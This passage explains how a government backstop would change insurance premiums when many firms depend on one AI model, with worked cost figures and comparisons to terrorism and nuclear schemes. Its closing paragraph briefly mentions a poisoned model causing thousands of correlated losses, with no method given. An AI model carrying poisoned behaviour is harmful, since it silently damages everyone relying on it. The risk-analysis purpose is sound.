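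A government backstop would lower the premium for the thousand firms that share one model. Suppose the government pays all losses above $100 million. The insurer's expected loss falls to 1% × $100 million = $1 million, or $1,000 per policy, and its capital costs fall to 10% × $99 million = $9.9 million, or $9,900 per policy. The premium before expenses is $10,900, the same as when the losses were independent. The government's expected bill is 1% × $900 million = $9 million a year. If it charged the firms for that, each would pay another $9,000, for a total of $19,900. This is still far below the $109,000 premium without the backstop, because a government can borrow after a disaster and needn't hold the capital in advance.

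If the government charged nothing, taxpayers would subsidise the firms by $9 million a year, and the firms would have less reason to avoid depending on one model. Trout and colleagues acknowledge evidence that the American terrorism backstop, which they call a straight subsidy, has encouraged risk-taking. The nuclear scheme has earned the government a modest net income.

The government's share is the hardest to price. Early nuclear insurers, whose engineers inspected the plants, estimated one serious incident in 400 reactor-years. That proved roughly right, while a government report of the time estimated one in 20,000. But a reactor design lasts for decades and nobody searches it every day for new ways to make it fail, so the insurers' success is weak evidence that anyone could price a widespread attack on AI systems.

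A backstop also needs a definition of the event that triggers it. Cyber insurers have asked for federal support several times, and Schwarcz and Wolff report that it was never clear which attacks the government would count as catastrophic or what it would want in exchange. A poisoned model would make the trigger harder to apply, because investigators would have to trace thousands of separate losses to the same hidden cause before anyone knew whether the government had to pay.
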